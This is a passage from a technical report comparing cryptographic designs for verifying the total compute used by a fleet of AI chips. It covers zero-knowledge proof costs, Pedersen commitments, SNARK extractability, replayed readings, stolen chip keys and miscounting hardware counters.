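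A sensible compromise would fix the counter, the sequence number and the key storage in hardware, and leave only the output format to firmware. Both sides would still have to trust the firmware to pass on the counter's value correctly. Switching formats would be simple if the parties did it at the end of an accounting period. The chip would sign its final reading in both the old and new formats, and the new period would start from that value.

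## What each design costs the operator and the verifier

Both designs require little work from the chip, but they differ more in the work they require from the operator and the verifier. With signed readings, the operator has to prove that thousands of signatures are valid, whereas with signed commitments the verifier checks the signatures openly. For the example fleet, the operator's proof would cover 20,000 signature checks if it uses only first and last readings, or 7.2 million if it uses hourly readings.

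### Twenty thousand signature checks in a circuit

A software listing on Ecosyste.ms gives 163,239 constraints for one ECDSA check. For the fleet, that makes

20,000 × 163,239 = 3,264,780,000,

or about 3.3 billion constraints.

This count is too low for secret readings, because the circuit was designed to hide who signed a message, not the message itself. It rearranges the ECDSA equation, an idea Personae Labs developed from the forum post *Efficient ECDSA signature verification using Circom*. The verifier computes two points, T = R/r and U = −(e/r)G, and the circuit only has to show that sT + U equals the public key Q. In the small ECDSA example earlier, with r = 3, s = 13, e = 5 and R = 4G, the points are T = 14G and U = 11G. Then 13T + U = 193G, which is 3G, the public key.

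The circuit does one scalar multiplication instead of the usual two. But anyone who sees U can test guesses for the hash e, and so for the metered count, so a metering circuit would have to compute U in secret. The circuit's low count also depends on giving it precomputed multiples of T, which is different for every signature. Without them, the circuit's count rises to 1,401,956 per check, or 28 billion for the fleet.

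Matching the proof system's arithmetic to the curve makes a much bigger difference. *Scalable batch verification of ECDSA for blockchain using IVC* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this and needs about 4,000 constraints per check, compared with 1,508,136 when the circuit has to emulate the curve's arithmetic. At that rate, the fleet would need 80 million constraints. The-paper's circuit leaves out the hash because the messages are public. Including the hash would add roughly 24,000 constraints per check, six times as many as the signature, if it needed as many as Backes and colleagues gave for SHA-1.

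With estimates for the same job ranging from 80 million to 28 billion, measured times are a better guide. Frigo and shelat's 2024 result of about 60 milliseconds per signature gives

20,000 × 0.06 s = 1,200 s = 20 minutes,

7,200,000 × 0.06 s = 432,000 s = 5 days.

These figures leave out hashing. They also assume that the times can be added together, that one processor core does everything, and that no work is shared between checks. If the work divided evenly, 16 cores would finish 20,000 readings in 75 seconds and 7.2 million in 7.5 hours. Frigo and shelat's newer results, on a faster processor, suggest about 16 milliseconds for each extra reading, including its hash. At that rate, a single core would need a little over five minutes for 20,000 readings and 32 hours for 7.2 million.

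Even at the slower rate, proving takes five days on one core, or 120 core-hours, which costs only $6 at an assumed five cents per core-hour.

Checking the proof could take the verifier longer than checking the signatures directly. In the newer results, each extra signature added about 6.5 milliseconds to verification, while an ordinary signature check takes well under a millisecond. If that 6.5-millisecond increase held, verifying a proof covering 20,000 signatures would take over two minutes.

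### Fitting the proof into memory

Also, 20,000 separate proofs at 60 milliseconds each would not prove a total. Each one shows that some secret reading has a valid signature, but nothing connects the readings to a sum.

One large circuit could check all the signatures and add the readings, but it would need a lot of memory. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a machine with 16 gigabytes, the machine could handle at most 2,048 signatures, which took more than 10 gigabytes. Memory grew in proportion to the number of signatures, so 20,000 would need about 100 gigabytes, which a large server has. The 7.2 million hourly readings would need about 35 terabytes. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, found a similar limit when proving AI computations. One of their proofs ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte GPU but finished on an 80-gigabyte one.

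Another option is to link many small proofs through commitments. The operator commits to each reading and proves that the commitment contains the number the chip signed. The verifier then multiplies the commitments, as in the signed-commitment design, and the operator adds a range proof. *Vega* (Kaviani and Setty, 2026) describes a proof system that can prove statements about committed values. For an 896-byte identity credential, a proof containing two P-256 signature checks takes 62 milliseconds to generate on 16 virtual processors and 17 milliseconds to verify. The proof is 83 kilobytes.

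With one such proof per chip, covering its first and last readings, the fleet would need about 10 minutes of proving and 3 minutes of verification, and the proofs would total 830 megabytes. The proving time is probably optimistic, because Vega handles the credential and its issuer's signature in a separate step, which the owner does once and reuses for every website. An operator proves each reading only once, so it would have to do that step every time. On the other hand, a reading is much shorter than 896 bytes.

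### Folding many checks into one

Folding merges two claims about the same circuit into one claim of the same size. Suppose the circuit has a single constraint, x · y = z, and the operator has two solutions, (2, 3, 6) and (4, 5, 20). Adding them gives (6, 8, 26), which fails because 6 · 8 = 48. So the operator multiplies the second solution by a random challenge before adding. With a challenge of 10, the result is x = 42, y = 53 and z = 206. The merged claim has a looser form,

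x · y = (1 + 10) · z + 10 · t,

where t is a correction that the operator must commit to before it learns the challenge. Here t = −4, and both sides equal 2,226.

If the second solution were false, say (4, 5, 21), the operator would need t = −15 to balance the equation, or t = −16 if the challenge were 11. It has to choose t before it sees the challenge, so it would almost certainly be caught when the challenge comes from a huge range. Further claims fold into the merged one in much the same way, and only the last merged claim needs a full proof.

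BEATS, the system that Liu and colleagues built, folds ECDSA checks in groups. With 32 signatures per group, it proved 2,048 signatures in 45 seconds on eight cores, compared with 776 seconds for the single large circuit. It used less than a gigabyte of memory, and its proof is about 10 kilobytes and takes 0.44 seconds to check. At that rate of 22 milliseconds per signature, the fleet would need just over 7 minutes for 20,000 readings and 44 hours for 7.2 million. The tests went up to about a million signatures, so only the 7-minute estimate is within the measured range.

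BEATS is not yet a metering system, because its verifier sees every message and signature. Liu and colleagues say the signatures could become secret inputs. A metering version would also have to hide the messages, hash them inside the circuit and add up the counts.

The operator also doesn't have to wait until the end of the month, because BEATS can fold in signatures as they arrive. Folding in the fleet's 10,000 readings each hour would take 220 seconds, about 6% of the hour.

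Recursion, in which one proof shows that other proofs are valid, would let the operator divide the work among machines. Each data hall could prove its own subtotal, and a final proof could check and add the subtotals without revealing them. The machine that combines the proofs can become a bottleneck. LambdaClass' *ethlambda* describes such a bottleneck on a test network for Ethereum, where recursion left fewer proofs to verify but slowed the combining node so much that it missed deadlines. Moving the combining work out of the time-critical path and compiling the code for the node's processor made combining about three times faster. An operator with a monthly deadline would have far more time.

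### The same fleet with signed commitments

Here the verifier does one ordinary signature check and one group operation per reading. The results for BEATS give a rough time for the signature check. Liu and colleagues found that checking signatures one by one became slower than checking a BEATS proof at about 1,000 signatures. The proof took between 87 and 440 milliseconds to check, depending on the group size, so an ordinary check took somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4 milliseconds. Using the slower figure,

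20,000 × 0.4 ms = 8 seconds,

7,200,000 × 0.4 ms = 48 minutes.

The group operation hardly matters, because combining two commitments takes one point addition and a signature check takes hundreds.

The verifier could check the signatures faster in batches. *Batch Verification of Modified ECDSA Signatures* (Keskinkurt Paksoy, ElSheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a few bits to each signature and cuts the checking time on P-256 by up to 53.9%. The chip would not have to change, because the operator can work out the extra bits when it checks each signature.

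The operator recomputes each commitment from its opening and checks the signature. Together these steps take about twice as long as the verifier's work, or 16 seconds for 20,000 readings. The operator then makes one range proof with about 85 binary digits. Each digit needs a few scalar multiplications, so the proof should take around a tenth of a second. Small general-purpose proofs are similarly fast. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026) reports 12.9 milliseconds to make a proof about a sealed bid and 0.9 milliseconds to check it.

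A message with a 16-byte identifier, an 8-byte sequence number, a 33-byte commitment and a 64-byte signature is 121 bytes long. The verifier would receive 2.4 megabytes for 20,000 readings, or 871 megabytes for 7.2 million. Both totals are far larger than a single folded proof, but the total for 20,000 readings is far smaller than 10,000 Vega proofs.

### Moving one check out of the circuit

The calculations above combine results from different machines and programs. *Privacy-Preserving On-chain Permissioning for KYC-Compliant Decentralized Applications* (Piper, Wolf and Heiss, 2025) makes a direct comparison on one machine. In its system, a user proves facts from a signed identity document, such as country of residence, to a program on a blockchain. The proof must show that the user owns the document, that a recognised issuer signed its contents and that the contents meet the conditions.

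The baseline circuit does all three jobs. In the alternative version, the issuer signs a hash of each claim, such as the user's country, and the blockchain program checks these signatures openly. The circuit only has to prove that each secret claim produces the hash the issuer signed, that it meets its condition and that the user owns it. One signature check, for ownership, stays in the circuit because doing it openly would reveal the user's public key.

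Piper and colleagues tested up to 16 conditions on a laptop processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. With 16, the proving times were:

| Type of condition | Issuer's signatures inside | Issuer's signatures outside |
|---|---|---|
| Value equals a given value | 26.35 s | 10.99 s |
| Value lies in a range | 25.42 s | 11.07 s |
| Value belongs to a set | 75.19 s | 52.34 s |

For equality, the compiled circuit shrank from 4.8 to 2.2 gigabytes and the proving key from 631 to 340 megabytes. Set membership gained less because most of its work is hashing through a tree, which stays inside the circuit in both versions. The cost of verifying the proof on the blockchain barely changed, but the program now also checks the signatures itself, which adds to the cost. It can reuse the results when the same claim comes up again.

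If the baseline checked one issuer signature per condition, moving each check outside the circuit saved about a second of proving time and 160 megabytes of compiled circuit. At that rate, checking signatures for 20,000 readings inside the circuit would add over 3 terabytes to its size. Newer systems have cut the time per signature to a small fraction of a second, so the experiment is better evidence that moving checks outside saves work than of how much it would save today.

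It also doesn't test the addition of commitments, because the circuit still hashes every claim. A chip that hashed its reading together with a random value and signed the hash would fall between the two designs. The verifier would check 20,000 signatures openly, and the operator would prove 20,000 hashes and a sum. At about 5 milliseconds per hash, the proof would take under two minutes on one core. This option suits a chip that can hash but can't compute a Pedersen commitment.

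### Choosing a signature scheme

Much of the older pessimism about signatures in circuits comes from early tools. The forum post that introduced the rearranged ECDSA circuit describes earlier circuits with proving keys of nearly a gigabyte. zkSecurity recounts a competition entry that took 10 minutes to prove 50 ECDSA signatures on a consumer device, or 12 seconds each. By 2023, Babel and Sedlmeir had tested such proofs on several edge devices and considered them fast enough for phones (*Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs*).

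General-purpose tools are still slow. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) proves that a simulated processor ran a program correctly, so developers can use existing signature code without designing a circuit. Bak (2026), in *zk-X509*, used one to prove ownership of ordinary digital certificates. Each proof checks three signatures and takes the following number of simulated processor cycles:

| Signature scheme | Cycles for three checks |
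|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 | 11.8 million |
| RSA-2048 | 17.4 million |
| ECDSA with P-384 | 47.8 million |

In the RSA version, signature checks account for about 99% of the cycles, so summing the counts would add almost no computation. Each further P-256 check adds about 3.9 million cycles. The P-256 proof took about five minutes on an Apple M1, or 100 seconds per signature. At that rate, one machine would need 23 days for 20,000 readings.

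Caliptra, the published root-of-trust design, has a P-384 engine. If an AI chip maker reused this engine to sign readings, the operator's proofs could take about four times as much computation as with P-256, at least in a zkVM without special support for P-384.

That special support can make a zkVM much faster. *Benchmarks Report* (2026) compares 15 proof systems on the same type of M1 machine. Miden, a zkVM with built-in elliptic-curve operations, proves one ECDSA signature in 346 milliseconds, while the circuit-based systems Barretenberg and ProveKit take 1.14 and 2.35 seconds. But 7 of the 15 systems do not hide their secret inputs, so they cannot be used for this purpose in their current form.

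Signatures that resist quantum computers widen the gap between the designs. *ZK-ACE* (Wang, 2026) estimates that checking a signature takes about 1.5 million constraints for ECDSA, at least 2 million for ML-DSA-44, and at least 5 million for SLH-DSA, a standard scheme that uses only hash functions. In the signed-commitment design, quantum-resistant signatures mainly add data. An ML-DSA-44 signature takes 2,420 bytes, so the fleet's 20,000 messages would grow from 2.4 to 50 megabytes.

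Ethereum's developers have a harder version of this problem. According to *Quantum Disruption* (2025), the network handles about 28,000 signed votes in each 12-second slot. Today's signatures combine into 96 bytes by simple addition. With ML-DSA-44, the separate signatures would take 67.7 megabytes per slot. Developers are therefore building systems that replace thousands of signatures with one proof, an approach that *SNARK-Based Aggregation* describes.

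The fastest measured system of this kind is *leanVM*, a small zkVM for Ethereum. It proves 1,426 signatures a second on an Apple M4 Max and produces a 327-kilobyte proof. The signatures use XMSS, another hash-based scheme. At that speed, 20,000 signatures would take 14 seconds and 7.2 million 84 minutes.

Standard hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA are far slower to prove. *Benchmarking SLH-DSA STARK Aggregation* (remix7531, 2026) reports proving batches of them with a general-purpose zkVM on GPUs. On NVIDIA's B200 AI accelerator, proving 512 signatures took 20 minutes, or about 2.3 seconds each. The proof was 454 kilobytes, compared with 3.8 megabytes for the signatures, and took at most 15 milliseconds to check.

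The hash function explains much of this difference. Checking a hash-based signature means computing hundreds of hashes. In *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026), checking each of 40 signatures from the related LMS scheme took 420 to 570 hash steps. Proving that many SHA-256 steps takes a lot of computation. *Lattice-based signature aggregation* describes making the signatures with Poseidon2 instead, a hash function designed for circuits.

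The table converts these speeds into times for the fleet, assuming that one machine does all the work and that time grows in proportion to the number of signatures. The first and third rows use Frigo and shelat's results.

| System and signature | Per signature | 20,000 readings | 7.2 million readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longfellow (2024), ECDSA P-256, one core | 60 ms | 20 min | 5 days |
| BEATS, ECDSA, eight cores | 22 ms | 7 min | 44 h |
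| Longfellow, ML-DSA-44 | 858 ms | 4.8 h | 72 days |
| Miden, ECDSA, M1 | 346 ms | 1.9 h | 29 days |
| zk-X509, ECDSA P-256, M1 | 100 s | 23 days | 23 years |
| RISC Zero, SLH-DSA, one B200 | 2.3 s | 13 h | 196 days |
| leanVM, XMSS, M4 Max | 0.7 ms | 14 s | 84 min |

An AI chip could use XMSS more easily than most devices. Each XMSS key contains a fixed number of one-time keys, and using one twice lets others forge signatures, so the device has to keep count of how many it has used. A metering chip already needs a sequence number that survives a power loss, and that number could serve as the count. With a million one-time keys, the chip could sign hourly for more than a century. But Ethereum's votes are public, so a metering version of leanVM would need to hide the messages, and the chip would need to support an unusual hash function. These changes would remove much of the appeal of signing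 plain readings with standard hardware.

### How often chips report

How many readings the proof has to include affects the cost more than most choices of proof system. For 10,000 chips over 30 days, one core would need:

| Readings used in the proof | Number | ECDSA in the circuit, 60 ms each | Open checks, 0.4 ms each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last | 20,000 | 20 min | 8 s |
| Daily | 300,000 | 5 h | 2 min |
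| Hourly | 7.2 million | 5 days | 48 min |
| Every minute | 432 million | 300 days | 2 days |
| Every second | 25.9 billion | 49 years | 120 days |

The chips can report more often than the proof requires. If the cap is monthly and the counters never reset, the operator can archive the readings between those the proof uses.

When accounting periods are consecutive, the last reading of one month is also the first of the next. With signed commitments, the verifier can keep the old commitments and check only 10,000 new signatures each month. With signed readings, the verifier has no commitments to keep, so the operator has to prove the old signatures again unless each month's proof also produces commitments to the final readings.

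### Combining readings before the proof

A device in each server could add up its chips' counts and sign the result. With eight chips per server, the fleet would have 1,250 such devices and 2,500 readings to prove. At 60 milliseconds each, that would take two and a half minutes. Alternatively, a single device could sign one log for the whole fleet, so the proof would need only one signature check. Most of the proving work would then be hashing the log, which is about 280 kilobytes in the flexHEG format. The fastest system in *Benchmarks Report* proves the SHA-256 hash of 2,048 bytes in 103 milliseconds, so the log might take about 14 seconds. As with any merged log, the verifier would also have to trust the combining device.

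A chip could also combine its own readings by signing only the root of a hash tree that contains all 720 of the month's messages. A verifier that needs every hourly commitment would then check 10,000 signatures instead of 7.2 million. Checking those signatures takes 4 seconds, and computing the millions of ordinary hashes is also fast.

The tree's saving could almost disappear inside a circuit. Each signature check it removes takes about 11 milliseconds to prove. Joining two branches means hashing 64 bytes, which SHA-256 processes as two blocks. Proving both would take about 10 milliseconds at Frigo and shelat's speed for a single block. The tree would make a real difference only with a hash function designed for circuits.

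### Where each design becomes impractical

With signed readings, the operator's proving work and its supply of CPU cores both grow with the number of chips. A server with eight accelerators commonly has a hundred or more CPU cores, so the example fleet has over 100,000. Proving an ECDSA reading from every chip would occupy 10 cores at one reading per minute and 600 at one per second. If the operator uses 1% of its cores for proofs, the limit is between one and two readings per chip per second. A fleet ten times larger would have the same limit if the operator can divide the proof among its machines.

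Slower signatures lower that limit. With SLH-DSA at the speed remix7531 measured, hourly readings would occupy 7 accelerators out of 10,000. Readings every minute would occupy almost 400, or 4% of the fleet, which is hard to justify. A zkVM as slow as the one in zk-X509 would need about 280 machines to keep up with hourly readings, so it suits only proofs that use a few readings per chip.

Fleet size matters more with signed commitments, because the verifier checks the signatures and its hardware doesn't grow with the operator's fleet. One core can check about 6.5 billion ECDSA signatures in 30 days. That is enough for 9 million chips reporting hourly, 150,000 reporting every minute or 2,500 reporting every second. A government inspectorate with one ordinary server could easily check hourly readings from any fleet of realistic size.

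A much weaker verifier, such as a phone or a program on a blockchain, might not be able to do even 20,000 checks. In *ACE Runtime* (2026), a blockchain design, validators check every signature, while outsiders can check a single combined proof in an assumed 0.5 milliseconds. Similarly, an operator using signed commitments could send the inspectorate all the signatures and give everyone else one proof that they are valid. The signed messages contain only commitments, so that proof could use the fast systems built for public signatures, including those that don't hide their inputs.

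## Whether the proved total rests on genuine chip output

A verifier that accepts a total relies on a chain of assumptions that starts at a physical counter. Most of these assumptions are the same in both designs.

| Link | Signed commitment | Signed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Work to counter | The counter registers all the work, and nobody can wind it back | Same |
| Counter to message | The firmware passes on the true value and never uses a sequence number twice | Same |
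| Message to signature | Only the chip has its private key, and nobody can forge its signature | Same |
| Message to number in the proof | The operator cannot open a commitment to a second number | The operator must know the signatures it makes claims about, and the circuit has no missing constraint |
| Readings to fleet | The verifier's list contains every chip, and each chip contributes the right readings | Same |
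| Total to limit | Nobody can make a false range proof | The same circuit makes the comparison |

A commitment helps show that the proved total is genuine only if it is tied to a chip's output. Suppose chips A, B and C used 60, 25 and 30 units, a total of 115, and the limit is 100. An operator that makes its own commitments can commit to 40, 25 and 30 instead, and its proof that the total of 95 is within the limit will pass every check. Binding stops the operator from changing the 40 later, but it doesn't show that the 40 came from chip A.

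### If the operator knows how g and h are related

In the modulo-23 example, g = 2 and h = 3, which equals 2^8. Anyone who knows this can rewrite the commitment g^m · h^r as g^(m + 8r). Two openings give the same commitment whenever they have the same value of m + 8r modulo 11.

The first chip committed to 3 with the random value 4, which gives 3 + 8 · 4 = 35, or 2 modulo 11. Opening the commitment as 0 with the random value 3 gives 0 + 8 · 3 = 24, which is also 2 modulo 11. This false opening passes the verifier's check because 2^0 · 3^3 = 27 ≡ 4 (mod 23), and 4 is the commitment that the chip signed.

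The second chip committed to 5 with the random value 2, so the honest total is 8 with the random value 6. The operator instead adds 0 + 5 and 3 + 2, and announces a total of 5 with the random value 5. The verifier computes 2^5 · 3^5 = 7,776 ≡ 2 and accepts, because this matches the product of the two signed commitments.

The signatures are genuine and the sequence numbers are right, so the verifier can't detect the false total. A range proof doesn't help either, because it shows only that the operator knows some opening within the limit, and this operator does. The same relation works on every chip that uses g and h, so anyone who learns it can falsify the whole fleet's total in every period.

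### Choosing g and h

As a precaution, designers usually derive h from a hash of a public phrase, such as the treaty's title. In the small group, they could hash the phrase to a number and square it modulo 23, since the squares are the eleven numbers in the group. If the hash gave 7, h would be 49 ≡ 3. On an elliptic curve, they treat the hash as an x-coordinate. Only about half of all x-coordinates belong to a point on the curve, so they add a counter to the phrase and hash again until they get one that does.

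To set up a known relation between g and h, a cheat would have to choose the power relating them first, calculate h from that power, and then find a phrase that hashes to that h, which means running the hash backwards. Trying thousands of phrases doesn't help, because each one gives an h whose relation to g is just as hard to find. Anyone can repeat the derivation and compare the result with the constants in the chip.

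In Rial and Danezis's scheme, by contrast, the supplier picks h, chooses a secret exponent α and sets g = h^α. Knowing α lets the supplier open any commitment to any number. This is safe in their setting because binding protects the supplier from households, and a supplier that used this trapdoor to accept a false bill would only cheat itself.

But the household needs protection from the supplier. The household signs its bill and any reading it reveals, so the supplier can't use the trapdoor to invent a different opening and blame the household for it. The supplier must also prove in zero knowledge that it knows α. Otherwise it could choose a g that isn't a power of h, and the random value would no longer hide the reading completely. For example, with g = 5 and h = 3 modulo 23, a commitment is a square exactly when the reading is even.

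Two rival states would each verify the other's fleet and operate their own. If all their chips use the same g and h, neither state can be allowed to know α. Each could instead choose the constants for the other's chips, but a spy who stole α could then falsify every total. Hashing involves no such secret, so it is the better choice for a treaty.

### Why the operator must know the signatures

In the signed-reading design, the verifier never sees the signatures, so the proof has to show that the operator has them. Proving only that valid signatures exist would not show that the chip produced the readings, because for any reading and any public key, some pair of numbers passes the ECDSA check, even if the chip never signed that reading. However, such a pair is hard to find without the chip's private key.

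Cryptographers define this kind of knowledge with an extractor, a program that takes everything the prover had and outputs the prover's secret inputs. Backes and colleagues use an extractor in their argument for the generic construction because it would recover a forged signature from any operator that proved a false total.

*On the (In)security of SNARKs in the Presence of Oracles* (Fiore and Nitulescu, 2016) identifies a gap in the argument. The standard definition guarantees an extractor for a prover that works alone from fixed inputs, but an operator can collect signatures from its chips while it prepares the proof.

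Treating the operator and its chips as a single large prover does not close the gap. This prover does have an extractor, but the extractor receives everything the prover had, including the chips' private keys. With those keys it can sign anything, so a signature it outputs is not a forgery and the argument fails.

### A signing device that breaks the guarantee

The gap could have been a mere weakness in the argument, but Fiore and Nitulescu construct a case in which the guarantee itself fails. They start with any secure signature scheme and add a strange feature. When the device receives a message, it does the following:

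1. It signs the message as usual.
2. It picks a hash function and a long random secret w, and calculates the hash x of w.
3. It treats the message as a program and runs it with x and w as inputs.
4. It returns the signature, the choice of hash function, x and the program's output, provided that the output is short enough.

Signature verification checks only the part from step 1, so forging a signature is as hard as before. The attacker asks the device to sign the SNARK's proving program. The device runs the program and returns a valid proof of the claim "I know a value that hashes to x". The attacker passes this proof to the verifier, who accepts it even though the attacker never had that value.

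No extractor can recover w, because the attacker's data don't contain enough information. Suppose proofs are at most 1,000 bits long and hashes are 256 bits. If w has 1,384 bits, the proof and the hash together leave at least 128 bits of w undetermined. An extractor that found a value with the right hash would almost certainly find one other than w, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find a second value with the same hash. Fiore and Nitulescu prove that such a signature scheme exists for every limit on proof length, assuming only that one-way functions exist, which nearly all cryptography assumes.

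### When the guarantee returns

The choice of proof system can restore the guarantee. In Silvio Micali's 1994 proof system, the prover commits to its work through a hash function, and an extractor can read the secret inputs from the prover's calls to that function. Fiore and Nitulescu show that this extraction works whatever the signing device does, if one treats the hash as an ideal random function. Longfellow's Ligero component also commits through hashes, so a similar argument ought to work for it, but Fiore and Nitulescu don't examine that system.

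The signing device can also be made safe by having it hash each message together with a fresh random string and sign the result. An attacker then can't choose the input to the signing step, and so can't feed it a program. With this change, any SNARK that tolerates some random extra data is extractable, again assuming an ideal hash. An actual circuit has to contain a real hash function, so extractability in practice is a conjecture.

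ECDSA hashes the message but adds no random string. A chip could put 16 random bytes in front of each reading. With a 16-byte identifier, an 8-byte sequence number and a 12-byte count, the message would be 52 bytes long, which still fits in one SHA-256 block.

The guarantee also holds if the operator collects all its signatures before it sees the proof system's public parameters, provided that the SNARK tolerates arbitrary extra data. A verifier could publish new parameters after each accounting period, but the chips would also have to switch to new signing keys. Otherwise, the operator could keep collecting signatures while it works on the proof.

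Fiore and Nitulescu give another positive result, which covers attackers that obtain signatures on almost every possible message. It does not help a fleet, because a 12-byte count alone has 2^96 possible values, far more than the chips could sign.

None of this threatens a sensibly designed meter, since a chip maker has no reason to build one that runs its messages as programs. Fiore and Nitulescu describe their counterexamples as artificial, and Nitulescu (2019) calls the signing device "malign" in *A tale of SNARKs*.

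A milder mistake, and a much easier one to make, is to have the chip sign readings and attestation reports with the same key without marking the two kinds of message differently. Attestation protocols usually have a chip sign a number that the requester chose, to show that the report is fresh. The operator could then request an attestation with a "random" number that encodes a false reading, and get back a genuine signature on it. A separate key for readings prevents this, and both designs need one.

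The extraction gap is less of a problem for signed commitments. Their range proof must also show knowledge of an opening, since every Pedersen commitment has an opening to every number. But the extractor can safely receive the chips' private keys, as long as it doesn't know the relation between g and h, so the binding argument still holds. The verifier checks the signatures itself.

### Repeated, replayed and missing readings

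A genuine signature stays valid forever, so an operator can try to cheat without forging one. Chip A's counter went from 1,200 to 1,240 over the month. If the operator submits the 1,200 reading as both the first and the last, chip A appears to have done no computation.

In Rial and Danezis's protocol, the supplier keeps its own count for each meter. It adds one for each reading on the bill and checks the reading's signature against that count, ignoring any number the household supplies. A repeated, skipped or old reading therefore fails the check. The supplier carries the count over to the next bill, so no reading can appear on two bills or be left out between them.

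A verifier that uses only first and last readings needs the same continuity, so it should require each month to start from the reading that ended the previous one. If May ends with chip A's reading 720 and the operator is allowed to start June from reading 760, forty hours of work are counted in neither month.

The end of the period is harder to check, because the operator can claim that a chip was switched off early and that reading 700 was its last. The signed count of outputs that Rial and Danezis suggest would show whether there were later readings, provided the chip signs it at the end of the period. To prevent the operator from submitting an earlier count, the chip could include a random number that the verifier publishes when the period ends. A chip without power can't sign the count, so the verifier could assume that it ran at full speed for every hour without a reading, which is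 3.6 × 10^18 FLOPs per hour for a chip in the example fleet.

Because the counters are cumulative, leaving out a chip's last readings usually just delays when its use is counted. That use stays uncounted only if there are no later readings from the chip, which is a good reason to inspect chips that the operator declares broken.

With signed readings, the operator could also hide the labels and prove only that they all differ. That isn't enough, because "chip A, reading 719" and "chip A, reading 720" are different labels, so the operator could fill the whole proof with readings from its least busy chip. The circuit would have to confirm that every chip on the list appears with the right two readings. Hiding the labels would then conceal very little, so the verifier may as well write the list of labels itself.

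### One stolen key

An operator that extracts a chip's private key can sign any reading for that chip, with any sequence number. Rial and Danezis call a meter's key "low-value" because it is useless against other meters. This reasoning works for households, where each meter has its own bill. In a fleet's total, one false reading can cancel the work of other chips, just as a reset counter can.

The fleet that used 60, 25 and 30 units used 115 in total. An operator with chip C's key can sign a final reading 20 units below chip C's first reading. Chip C's use then becomes −20, and the total falls to 65. With one key out of 10,000, the operator could hide any amount of computing this way.

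The remedy is to prove for every chip that its use is not negative, which also catches resets. A stolen key can then hide only its own chip's work. In the example fleet, hiding a tenth of the capacity would take 1,000 keys.

For signed readings, the extra check adds fewer than a hundred constraints per chip, which is few compared with the signature checks. For signed commitments, it replaces one range proof with about 10,000. A chip's monthly maximum of 2.6 × 10^21 FLOPs fits into 72 bits, so each proof should take a little under a tenth of a second, or up to 17 minutes for the fleet on one core. That is close to the 20 minutes that Frigo and shelat's 2024 system would need to prove all 20,000 signatures. If the verifier wants to guard against key theft, signed commitments therefore lose much of their advantage in proving time.

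Past attacks suggest that such a theft is realistic. Monfared and colleagues list repeated successful attacks on the protected environments in Intel and AMD processors, including some that work by disturbing the voltage. They also cite low-cost attacks on the confidential-computing mode of NVIDIA's H100, and note that NVIDIA does not include advanced physical attacks among those the mode is meant to withstand. An operator owns its chips, so it can ruin some while practising an attack. The security proof by Rial and Danezis doesn't cover this case. It covers a dishonest supplier, household or meter, but it assumes that the meter resists tampering, which rules out a household that controls its meter.

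Signed commitments make the theft of a chip's key easier to trace, because the verifier keeps a signed message from every chip. If each chip stores its last few messages, an inspector can compare them with the operator's. Two different messages with the same sequence number show that the chip malfunctioned or that someone else has its key.

In the signed-reading design, the verifier has only a proof, which looks the same whoever made the signatures. The operator could supply a commitment to each reading along with the proof, so that an inspector has something to compare. If chip identities are hidden, a verifier that learned chip C's key had leaked couldn't tell which past totals depended on that key, and would have to ask the operator to prove them all again without chip C. If identities are visible, the verifier can see which totals include chip C's readings and count that chip as running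 at full capacity.

### A counter that measured wrongly

A signature shows what number a chip reported, but that number may be wrong. If every counter misses a tenth of the work, either design will produce a valid proof of a total that is a tenth too low. The proved total can also be too low if the host computer can reset or suppress a counter, as it can on today's GPUs.

A verifier could test a counter with a job of known size. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, and the counter should rise by that amount. Monfared and colleagues use timed matrix multiplications to estimate how busy a GPU is without relying on its counters. They present their measurements as heuristic indicators and do not claim that they withstand every attack. A tampered counter might count correctly whenever it detected a test, so the verifier would have to hide tests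 among ordinary work.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which include ML-DSA. The announcement doesn't name the vulnerable algorithms, which may well include those that both metering designs would use.

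The evidence for this is an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published three days earlier. It tells operators of sensitive government systems to look for certain algorithms, including Ed25519's signature family, pairing-based cryptography, and most elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with long keys, so the list could look the same without any new attack.

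If Valsorda is right, an operator could calculate a chip's P-256 private key from its public key without touching the chip, which would undermine both designs. The operator could also calculate the relation between the two fixed points of a Pedersen commitment, however carefully the chip makers had chosen them. Proofs based on pairings, such as Groth's, would also be in doubt. Longfellow's proofs rely on hash functions, so only the signatures inside them would be affected.

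A single calculation would break every commitment in the fleet, whereas forging readings would take one calculation per chip, as long as the verifier demands proof that no chip's use is negative. This difference matters if each calculation takes a lot of computing power.

As with the threat from quantum computers, signed readings are easier to repair than signed commitments. They need only ML-DSA signatures and a hash-based proof, while signed commitments also need a new kind of commitment. Valsorda thinks P-384 might serve as a stopgap, and Caliptra already has an engine for it. Rial and Danezis's commitments use RSA arithmetic, and the NSA's list doesn't mention RSA. But in a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, says he was briefed on the discovery and advises people to assume that it affects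 RSA as well as elliptic curves. Until the details are public, it would be unwise to build a 256-bit Pedersen commitment permanently into a chip.

Old readings would also be in doubt, because an operator that can calculate old signing keys can rewrite its archive. A P-256 reading from 2026 would therefore prove nothing on its own in 2030. With signed readings, the operator can easily prevent this by hashing each month's archive together with a random value and immediately giving the verifier the hash. With Pedersen commitments, the operator would need to do the same for the openings, because it could otherwise open old commitments to new numbers.

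## What the verifier learns and whether a chip can leak

The operator needs protection as well. It agrees to prove something about a total, so anything else that reaches the verifier is a leak. For a total based on first and last readings, the verifier receives the following:

| | Signed commitments, checked openly | Signed readings, checked in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifiers | Visible | Visible or hidden |
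| Number of chips | Exact | Exact, or only an upper bound |
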